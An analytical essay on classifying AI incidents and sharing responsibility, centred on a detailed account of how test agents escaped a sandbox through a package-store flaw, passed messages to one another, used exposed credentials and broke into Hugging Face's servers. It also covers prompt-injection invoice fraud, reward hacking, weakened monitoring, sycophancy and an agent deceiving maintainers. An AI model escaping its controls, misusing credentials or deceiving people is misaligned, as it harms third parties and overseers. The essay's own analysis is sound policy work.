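A skeptic could object that computer crime has always looked like this. When a hacker exploits a badly written database, the police look for the hacker, and nobody would record the theft as "software, unintentional". If the fraudster had sent his invoice to the clerk instead and she had paid it, few people would call her the cause.

This seems right about blame, since the fraudster is just as guilty when an agent reads his email. But computer security has never relied on a single label for such cases. A police file identifies a suspect, and an entry in a vulnerability database identifies a product and its weakness. The GCVE entry for EchoLeak can be useful to Microsoft without naming a culprit. Ordinary computer crime is therefore a good precedent for recording the attacker and the weakness separately.

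An agent also behaves less predictably than the systems that criminals usually exploit. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a customer named it, and could never have done so once the company removed the permission. An agent may obey a piece of text on one run and ignore it on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Training can make such an attack succeed less often, but one clean run can't confirm that it has stopped working. Limiting the agent's permissions is more like Hardy's remedy, because the limit holds whatever the model does.

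An agent also has some choice about how to carry out the attacker's wishes. The customer at Tymshare specified the whole harm when he typed the file's name. The fraudster who writes to the accounts agent is more like the clerk, because he too delegates a goal. Suppose the agent decides to update the supplier register with his account number, and next month it sends him another £4,000. He had hoped for one payment and didn't know that the firm kept a register. If coders go by his expectations, they will classify the first payment as Intentional and the second as Unintentional, although the same email caused both.

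A deceived employee is a closer comparison for a redirected agent than a compiler is, because an employee can hesitate, ask a colleague or refuse. Her firm would probably train her and require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. Those lessons would stay within one office, but a model works for many firms at once, and text that deceives it in one place may deceive it elsewhere. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If each firm recorded only that a criminal had robbed it, the developers of those models would have little reason to look for the weakness the thefts had in common.

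## Before or after deployment when agents are tested and changed in live use

When a forged email fools the wholesale firm's accounts agent, the theft exploits a weakness that arose months earlier, during the model's training. Timing, the third category of the Causal Taxonomy, can record only one of these moments. Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed once end users are using it, but they acknowledge that several stages might work better than two.

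Slattery and colleagues date some risks by when a fault enters the system and others by when somebody acts. In their examples, a coding error that leaves a vulnerability in a model counts as Pre-deployment, while misuse counts as Post-deployment. In an early version of the coding instructions, coders were asked whether a risk occurs before the AI is fully developed and deployed or after it is in use, which implied that development always ends when use begins. But timing in the database was mixed or unclear for several types of risk, including security vulnerabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals, and Slattery and colleagues infer that such risks may arise more than once over a system's life.

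### Latent conditions and active failures

A harm has at least three dates: when someone or something introduced the fault, when an event triggered it, and when the damage occurred. For the £3,200 payment, the IT department set the spending limit long before the Friday run. The mismatched invoice triggered the problem, and the firm lost the money a few steps later.

*Human Error: Models and Management* (2000), by the psychologist James Reason, distinguishes two causes of accidents, active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a system, such as pilots or nurses. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and others, and can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure and local circumstances to cause an accident. Reason thought latent conditions deserved more attention because people can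 find and repair them before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to predict.

At the wholesale firm, paying the unmatched account was the active failure, and the spending limit was a latent condition. But Reason was writing about people, and a developer makes an agent's model in a way that a hospital's designers don't make its nurses. The model's tendency to take a particular unsafe step comes largely from training, so that tendency is also a latent condition until the agent takes that step during a run.

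### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its research network.

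On July 8, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their test, and on July 10 one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset built to expose secrets on Hugging Face's servers when the servers processed it. By July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

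OpenAI's report describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 700 agents in the attack and conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. Its later timeline runs from July 9 to 13, and the intruder was inside its systems for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI connected the break-in to its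 own test only on July 20, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its research network.

Under the MIT definition, the research model's part in this attack counts as Pre-deployment because the model never had an end user. But the danger had spread beyond the laboratory, as it did in Anthropic's security tests, and another company had to rebuild its servers. The label is strange here because many readers would take "pre-deployment" to mean that the danger was still contained.

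The label also depends on what was known when the coder chose it. On July 16, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, and thought it might be a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model. Either would already have been in use, so a coder relying on that disclosure would have chosen Post-deployment. The damage hadn't changed five days later, but OpenAI's statement made Pre-deployment the better choice.

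GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because the model was on sale, but the copies under test ran with weaker safeguards than any customer's copy. Sol's part is Post-deployment if "the AI" in the definition means the model, and Pre-deployment if it means the model together with its instructions and safeguards. A coder who chose the first reading and counted both models would have to record the whole incident as Other, because it would span both phases.

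The second reading seems better for agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and surrounding program used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests indicate, but even a much smaller effect would mean that a model's behavior in one setup is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

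### When the faults entered

OpenAI's technical report dates enough of the earlier events to separate the three times.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Part in the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The research model receives rewards for getting around obstacles by unintended routes | Latent condition |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file, and a message board grows from such notes | Latent condition |
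| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time an internal team sees some of this activity | Warning |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Warning |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes the compromised Artifactory offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing | Partial repair |
| July 8 | Agents find new ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages | Active failure |
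| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Harm |

One training task shows how the first condition could develop. An agent had to make a social media post display a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted privileges on the machine, used them to take control, and changed the time. It earned a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the research model's training runs. The model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available.

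The test itself prompted agents to look for a way out, which they had less reason to do when a task was solvable. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board.

The on-call advice of June 27 is difficult to classify in Reason's terms. The staff were on the front line that day, so a bad decision by them would be an active failure. For the July break-in, however, the advice left a latent condition. Coders would have to agree on which harm they were explaining before they could apply the distinction consistently.

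Parties other than OpenAI caused some of the faults. The flaws in Artifactory came from its vendor, JFrog. Users had exposed the Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face's own software ran code hidden in datasets. People were already using these products, so "before deployment" applies only to the research model, one of several products that had to fail.

The Pre-deployment label is useful in one way here, since a regulator can see from it that checks at release would have come too late. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

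### What changes after release

On April 25, 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several training changes that had each seemed harmless, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests and a small user trial looked good. It edited the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

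A coder would probably choose Post-deployment because ChatGPT was in public use. But the fault arose while OpenAI was training a version that no customer had tried, so it would ordinarily be called a development fault. The ratings came from people using ChatGPT, so their use of the product was also part of developing the next version.

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Without any new training, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

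Both cases are classified as Post-deployment, but they call for different precautions. OpenAI needed to test a new version better before releasing it, while xAI needed to control who could edit a few lines of text. Recording when each fault was introduced would distinguish the two cases.

Neither chatbot was carrying out a delegated goal, but developers and operators can change an agent in the same ways, and in others. Suppose the wholesale firm's agent only sorted invoices until March, when the IT department connected it to the payment service. A misread account number that used to cause a filing error could now cost the firm thousands of pounds, even though the model hadn't changed.

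When an agent has stored memory, harm can occur months after the fault that caused it. In April, a fraudster's email might persuade an agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks, and in June the agent might use that note to pay the fraudster. Something similar happened at OpenAI on July 19, when agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to make themselves administrators again.

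Customers can also train a model further on their own data. If the firm used its past payments as examples, and its clerks had rarely kept records of the invoices they refused, the agent might learn to pay invoices it should refuse. For the developer, this training happens after deployment, but the firm would see it as happening before deployment because its clerks have not yet started using the system.

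| Case | Fault introduced | Triggered | Harm | Likely Timing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | In training and in the test setup | During the July tests | July 11–13 | Pre-deployment |
| GPT-4o | In training the update | When people used the new version | In their conversations | Post-deployment |
| Grok | In the prompt, on May 14 | When people's posts prompted replies | In those replies | Post-deployment |
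| The agent's saved note | In April, by an outsider | By an invoice in June | On payment | Post-deployment |

### Models that stay inside the company

Only a few of OpenAI's staff used the research model. Under the MIT definition, a model like this always counts as Pre-deployment, however much work it does.

The definition doesn't settle whether employees can be end users. An AI company might let its own accounts office pay suppliers with an agent it has not released. The office's clerk does the same job as the clerk at the wholesale firm, and an unpaid supplier is just as badly off, so it would make sense to call the clerk an end user and any resulting loss Post-deployment. A coder who treats everyone at the company as a developer would label the loss Pre-deployment. Counting employees as end users wouldn't change the label for the Hugging Face incident, however, because OpenAI's staff were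 testing the research model and not relying on it to do a job.

An internal model can also affect products even if it is never released. Developers sometimes use one model as a teacher by training another on its outputs, and the second model may acquire unwanted behavior along with skills. OpenAI now plans to evaluate these teacher models, and others it uses only internally, for misaligned behavior. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it.

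### Lifecycle stages and the EU AI Act

Official standards already divide a system's life into more stages. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, lists inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. The Hugging Face incident would fall under verification and validation, which is more useful than Pre-deployment because it identifies testing as the activity that went wrong. However, assigning the whole incident to one stage would still leave out what the model learned in training.

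The European Union's AI Act uses legal events instead. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, to the organization that will use it or for the provider's own use. The second term can cover the unreleased accounts agent, since a company can put a system into service without selling it.

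The EU AI Act's distinction between before and after release helps less with tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, but its agents turned it into one in real-world conditions. The Act doesn't rely entirely on the release date, because it also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from development.

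A third term, "substantial modification", covers a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. The accounts agent might well not count as high-risk, but an incident database could use the same idea. Recording who connected the payment service, and when, would lead investigators to the IT department.

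The legal threshold would be too high for this purpose, because it excludes changes the provider planned for and would hardly apply to a single saved note. A database would be more useful if it logged any change that could plausibly have contributed to the harm, whether or not the change was legally substantial.

Coders could record separate stages for when the fault was introduced, when it was triggered and when the harm occurred. For the Hugging Face incident, they would record training and test design for the faults, and testing for the trigger and the harm. But coders would probably agree less often, because news reports usually give the date of the harm and seldom the date the fault was introduced. The dates in OpenAI's case became public only because the company investigated its own training runs and published the results. For many incidents, coders would have to enter "unknown" for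 when the fault was introduced.

### Where the two-part split works

The simpler scheme remains useful for risks that arise at one moment. If a hiring system disadvantages some applicants because its training data were incomplete, its developer could have corrected the fault before release. The man who faked a video of a finance director misused a generator after release, when it was working as designed. Timing separates these two risks correctly, and a coder can usually classify each from a one-sentence description.

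Slattery and colleagues suggest using the category to search their database, for example to separate sources about training on toxic material from sources about systems that show such material to the public. A regulator writing pre-release checks for companies could start with the first group. The split also suits products that don't change after release, such as a photo-sorting program that receives no updates.

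## Philosophical and legal accounts of shared responsibility

The break-in at Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's training and test setup, a flaw in JFrog's software, credentials that users had exposed, and the agents' own choices. Knowing when each of these occurred could still leave an investigator unsure whom to blame or who should pay for the rebuilt servers. Philosophers and lawyers debated harms with many contributors long before AI agents existed, and they usually treat cause, blame and payment as separate questions.

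Anyone whose act was a but-for cause of a harm helped to cause it, but blame requires more. Most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome, could consider the likely consequences and was free to choose otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. People who must answer for a harm have to explain it, repair it or pay for it, sometimes even when they did nothing wrong. According to an earlier version of the entry, people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal side of answering for a harm.

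Entity is meant to record only the cause, but a reader can easily take "Human" or "AI" as a judgment about who is to blame. When the supplier's bookkeeper mistyped the account number and the wholesale firm lost £3,200, the three questions had different answers.

| Party | Helped cause the loss? | To blame? | Has to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Yes, by mistyping the number | Slightly, for carelessness | Perhaps to the supplier |
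| Clerk | Yes, by asking for the payment | Probably not, since she never saw the number | To her manager, with an explanation |
| IT department | Yes, if a person approving the payment would have noticed | Yes, if it should have expected mismatches | To the firm's managers |
| Agent | Yes, by choosing the account | Philosophers disagree | No, since it has no money and nothing to lose |
| Wholesale firm | Yes, through its staff and its agent | Philosophers disagree | Yes, since it still owes the supplier |

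### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organization, and he thought both responses distort responsibility. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible often stops there. Blaming only the organization treats its members as all equally guilty or all innocent, whatever each did.

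Thompson preferred to look for personal responsibility. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) makes this easier to apply by advising investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused a whole oil spill, but somebody skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also advises them to be slow to accept ignorance as an excuse, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them. The firm's IT department couldn't have known that the sixth invoice would contain a typing mistake, but anyone who sets up a payment system should expect some invoices to have the wrong account number.

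He concedes that this approach has a limit, because the damage may be far greater than the individuals can fairly answer for, even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it. He therefore proposes that investigators separate people's errors from defects in the organization, and that the organization then appoint named overseers to find and fix such defects. He admits the irony that this adds more hands to a problem of many hands. But if the overseers neglect this job, everyone will know whom to blame next time.

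The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson complains that its report blamed a "failure of imagination" and used phrases such as "information was not shared". Someone who wanted to redesign the jobs involved couldn't learn from the report who had failed to share the information, or why. An incident record that gives the cause as "AI" has much the same defect. Under Thompson's account, the record would instead list what each person did or failed to do, what they knew, what else they could have done, and who now oversees the arrangement.

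In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to software. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability she described, one of which is many hands. The other three are that developers can excuse failures by treating bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies can own software without being liable for what it does.

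Blaming the computer is the barrier that matters most for Entity. A coder who enters "AI" may mean only that the model chose the account, but the company that set up the agent can cite the label as an excuse. Nissenbaum was concerned with answerability, so a record that followed her approach would name whoever owes the public an explanation separately from the technical cause. This is useful even when nobody deserves much blame. OpenAI still had to try to explain why its agents had weakened their own monitoring, even though it could not.

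### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some machines no responsible person can be found. He compares two vehicles on Mars. A technician on Earth steers the first by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the cost. The second vehicle learns to choose its own route by storing pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using information it had gathered on Mars.

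Another of his examples is an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale.

His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
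2. An operating manual normally gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules during use.
3. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing number of machine actions to be responsible for them. He had in mind machines that learn as they operate, whereas an AI agent's model usually doesn't learn during a run. But he also observes that the programmers of such machines transfer part of their control to the environment, and this fits an agent that reads emails from strangers.

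The weak step in Matthias's argument is treating control over a particular action as necessary for any responsibility. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a separate point, although it is the main one for preventing harm. The IT department couldn't predict the payment to the wrong account, but it did control whether the agent could pay an account outside the register. Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error. But people are still responsible for risks. Few would excuse a driver with worn brakes because he couldn't predict at which corner they would fail.

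In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new kinds of technological entity. A distinction by the philosopher David Shoemaker, whose work Tigard cites, helps explain how. It separates the questions of whose character an act reflects, who owes reasons for it, and who may fairly be blamed. An AI agent's conduct might leave one of these questions without a good answer but not the others.

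Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) take a similar approach but accept that the problem is real, and they divide the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no public body that can give citizens an account, or nobody who feels a duty to prevent the harm. Other philosophers think that AI makes many people responsible. This view fits the agent incidents better, because in most of them several people made decisions that they could have made differently.

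Matthias has since shifted his emphasis, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That sounds more like a failure to enforce responsibility than a lack of anyone to hold responsible.

His original argument still suggests giving incident databases a way to record that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm. They lack one now, and the value "Other" is too broad to convey this.

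### Everyone in the network

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) examines harm that results from actions that are each morally neutral. Suppose Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and the two actions together cause a disaster. It doesn't follow that they meant to cause it. Anyone who looks only for bad intentions will therefore find nobody responsible. The wholesale firm's chain of three agents, each following a sensible rule, is an example.

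Floridi would start from the condition of whatever was harmed and work backward. He borrows the method from neural networks, whose training software measures the error in the output and passes it back through the network to adjust each connection. His procedure is:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of contributors that caused it.
3. Hold every contributor equally and fully responsible, by default.
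4. Change the contributors' behavior to improve the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The contributors may be people, programs or mixed teams, provided that they regulate their own actions to some extent, interact with one another and can learn from the results. They are responsible by default, without proof that any of them was careless or meant harm. A contributor can avoid responsibility by showing that it took no part.

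Two Dutch court cases illustrate the idea. The law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined them, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any one of them could easily have ended the situation. The law also allowed three boats to moor next to one another on a river. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

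All four boats were part of the obstruction, but the court excused three of them because they could do little about it. So "took no part" can't be the only excuse, and the ability to fix the problem matters at least as much as involvement. Floridi accepts that responsibility can sometimes vary with a contributor's ability to avoid the outcome. In the three-agent chain, the clerk is like the boats already at their moorings, while the IT department is more like a cyclist because it can change how the agents connect.

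The main objection to this account is that if everyone is responsible for everything, nobody has a particular reason to take care. Floridi acknowledges that a shared problem can become nobody's responsibility, writing that "too often 'distributed' turns into 'diffused'". He also notes that reckless drivers stay safe on a motorway because careful drivers make room for them.

His reply depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the rule and knows that the others know it. If all contributors expect to be held fully responsible, more of them will urge caution and restrain the rest. He would still blame reckless individuals for their own recklessness, adjust incentives where the burden falls unevenly, and rely on careful members to pressure careless ones.

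A simple calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose three people at the wholesale firm can each make a check that takes £20 worth of time and would certainly prevent a £3,200 loss. Without a check, the loss has a 1% chance of happening, so a check saves £32 on average. If the three would split the loss, each saves only about £10.67 by checking, less than the £20 it costs, so nobody has a reason to check. If each would be liable for the whole loss, each saves £32 and the check is worth making.

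Holding each of the three people fully responsible keeps the stakes high for everyone, but it doesn't settle who should do the check. One check is enough, so anyone who expects a colleague to do it gains nothing by doing it too, and all three may wait for one another. Appointing an overseer, as Thompson suggests, would settle who should act.

Floridi also admits that his rule can be unfair to people who couldn't have prevented the harm, and that it might discourage useful risk-taking. A database based on his account would replace the Entity field with an unranked list of every contributor, including the software. A regulator would still have to work out whom to contact.

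Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written after the summer's break-ins, assigns responsibility one step at a time. Burgess starts from the premise that no party can make promises on another's behalf. A receiver can refuse what it is sent, so it is responsible for accepting it. The language model need not respond to a request, and the program around the model need not carry out the tool call the model returns. Burgess gives the agent's owner the ultimate responsibility.

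This would give a coder one responsible party for each step, which is more than Floridi offers. But the principle has an ugly result when applied to a break-in. Hugging Face's servers accepted the dataset that the agents had built to attack them, so Hugging Face would be responsible for that step. Burgess makes the agent responsible for cleaning up any mess that involves third parties, so the victim doesn't have to. That seems right, but it is an extra rule about who should clean up, and it doesn't follow from receivers' ability to refuse.

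### Operators who absorb the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little to do with the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

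One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practice because of automation, and they made fatal errors. "Pilot error" is an accurate but incomplete account of the cause because it leaves out the people who designed a system that handed back control in such difficult conditions.

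The approval button at the wholesale firm could put the clerk in the same position, because she would press it without seeing the account number. A record based on Elish's analysis would include what the clerk could see, how long she had to decide and what she could change. Those facts could also count against her. She would deserve some of the blame if the screen had shown two different account numbers with a warning and she had clicked anyway.

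An essay on AIhub argues that the idea of a crumple zone is limited because the people who absorb blame after a failure also prevent most failures by constantly correcting the system. The AI then gets the credit for being reliable. In AISI's security test, for example, people outside AISI stopped the attack on the software project. A database that records only causes of harm would leave them out, although a developer could learn a lot from what they noticed.

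### Groups as agents

Some decisions belong to a group in a way they don't belong to any of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue this in *Group Agency* (2011) with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers at the wholesale firm must decide whether the accounts agent may pay suppliers without approval. They agree to allow this if the agent checks accounts reliably and the firm can afford an occasional loss.

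| Manager | Does it check accounts reliably? | Can the firm afford a loss? | Should it pay without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each of the two conditions and follow the results, the firm lets the agent pay, even though two of the three think it shouldn't. The decision comes from the voting procedure, so an investigator who asked each manager for an opinion would not find majority support for it.

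List and Pettit conclude that a group can itself be fit to be held responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. They discuss the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts did not convict any individual. If investigators could blame only individuals, a company might arrange its work so that no one person ever did anything very wrong.

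OpenAI meets these conditions well enough. The people who designed the training tasks, gave the on-call advice and reopened the package store may each have acted defensibly, even though the company as a whole ran a test it could not contain. A record based on this account would name the company and describe its decision procedure. Thompson accepts that organizations can bear some responsibility and objects only to holding them alone responsible, because individuals have to carry out the reforms.

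*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites List and Pettit in suggesting that AI agents can form group agents much as people form corporations, with aims that differ from those of their members. It also warns that the problem of many hands makes accountability hard to track in large systems of agents. The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for a contact list that didn't exist are a poor candidate for a group agent, because they shared a mistake but had no settled way of making decisions together. Even a well-organized group of agents would have no money to compensate a victim, so someone would still have to look for the people behind it.

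### How the law finds someone to answer

Courts have to decide cases, so they can't leave open the question of who is responsible, as philosophers can. They have several ways to decide whom to hold liable without first settling whether a human or a machine was "the" cause.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who drops a lit cigarette and sets fire to some bracken. As the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and a forest burns down. The cigarette is still a but-for cause, but the stranger caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act by a later person usually breaks the causal chain. An ordinary breeze that spreads the flames doesn't break it, though an extraordinary coincidence may.

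The fraudster who forged the sixth invoice is like the man with the petrol. His act would normally relieve of liability those who had only given him an opportunity, but courts still hold liable anyone who had a duty to guard against that kind of act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had left a client's house unlocked. A supplier whose bank details the firm had promised to protect might make a similar argument about an agent that follows strangers' instructions.

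An AI agent's choice is harder to fit into Hart and Honoré's approach. It isn't a free and informed human act, so it would be more like a natural event, such as wind, and whether it breaks the chain of causation would depend on how extraordinary it was. Willison and AISI disagreed about how surprising the conduct of AISI's agents was, and a court would have to decide between views like theirs. Whether to classify the cause as Human or AI then depends on what the operator should have expected, which evidence can help settle.

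A company generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The rule covers employees who do their job improperly, but not those pursuing their own ends. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had leaked his colleagues' payroll data, because he was acting on a personal grudge.

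An AI agent that deceives strangers to finish its task is like an employee doing a job badly, so by analogy its operator would be liable. The analogy has no direct legal force, because an agent isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. It also fits poorly when an agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. On a strict reading, the operator would not be liable in those cases, which are the ones that worry people most.

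Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Floridi notes that strict liability also often applies to people who keep animals, since nobody can sensibly ask what the animal intended. For an AI agent, the defect is the hard part to show. A model that follows a planted instruction once in 200 attempts may be safer than its competitors, but a court would still have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect better.

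### Three new legal instruments

Lawmakers have started to adapt these rules to AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume the product is defective if the victim shows that this is likely.

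Some of the rules suit harms with many contributors. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer's liability also doesn't shrink because an outsider helped cause the damage, for example by exploiting a security weakness. The maker of a defective agent would therefore still be liable if someone else's malicious email contributed to the harm.

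But the directive protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury, and the loss of property or data that the victim doesn't use purely for work. A family might have a claim if an agent erased their photographs, but the wholesale firm would have no claim for its £3,200, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the excuse that Nissenbaum warned about. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people were also at fault. The statute doesn't settle how a database should code Entity. A coder could accurately enter "AI" for an incident even if the defendant may not use that fact as a defense.

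In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the harm. As of December 4, 2026, the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The victim of a break-in

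In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) writes that the law would be clear if a person had broken into a company, but nobody is quite sure who is liable when an AI agent breaks into one it was never meant to touch. Hugging Face knows that OpenAI's agents attacked it, and OpenAI has said so publicly, but it is still unclear which legal rule would make OpenAI pay.

The main US computer-crime statute covers people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The EU directive would not help Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a company and because a manufacturer has a defense if it never put the product on the market or into service, which is true of the research model behind most of the attack. The draft SAFE AI Act describes the situation almost exactly, but it isn't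 law.

The remaining claim is negligence, for which Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a foreseeable loss. In a California court, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy. The earlier escapes in May and June would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen another. OpenAI could reply that users had exposed the credentials and that Hugging Face's own software ran code hidden in a dataset, and a court might reduce any award for that reason. Courts also often limit claims for purely financial loss.

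Other victims would find it harder to bring a legal claim. The two maintainers whom AISI's agent tried to deceive suffered no financial loss that a court could easily measure. A small business might never learn whose agent had entered its systems. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that when agents delegate to agents at other companies, both the decisions and the evidence are split among those companies. The log that identifies the operator may belong to a model provider that the victim has never dealt with. Hugging Face could rely on OpenAI's published investigation, but few victims will have anything comparable.

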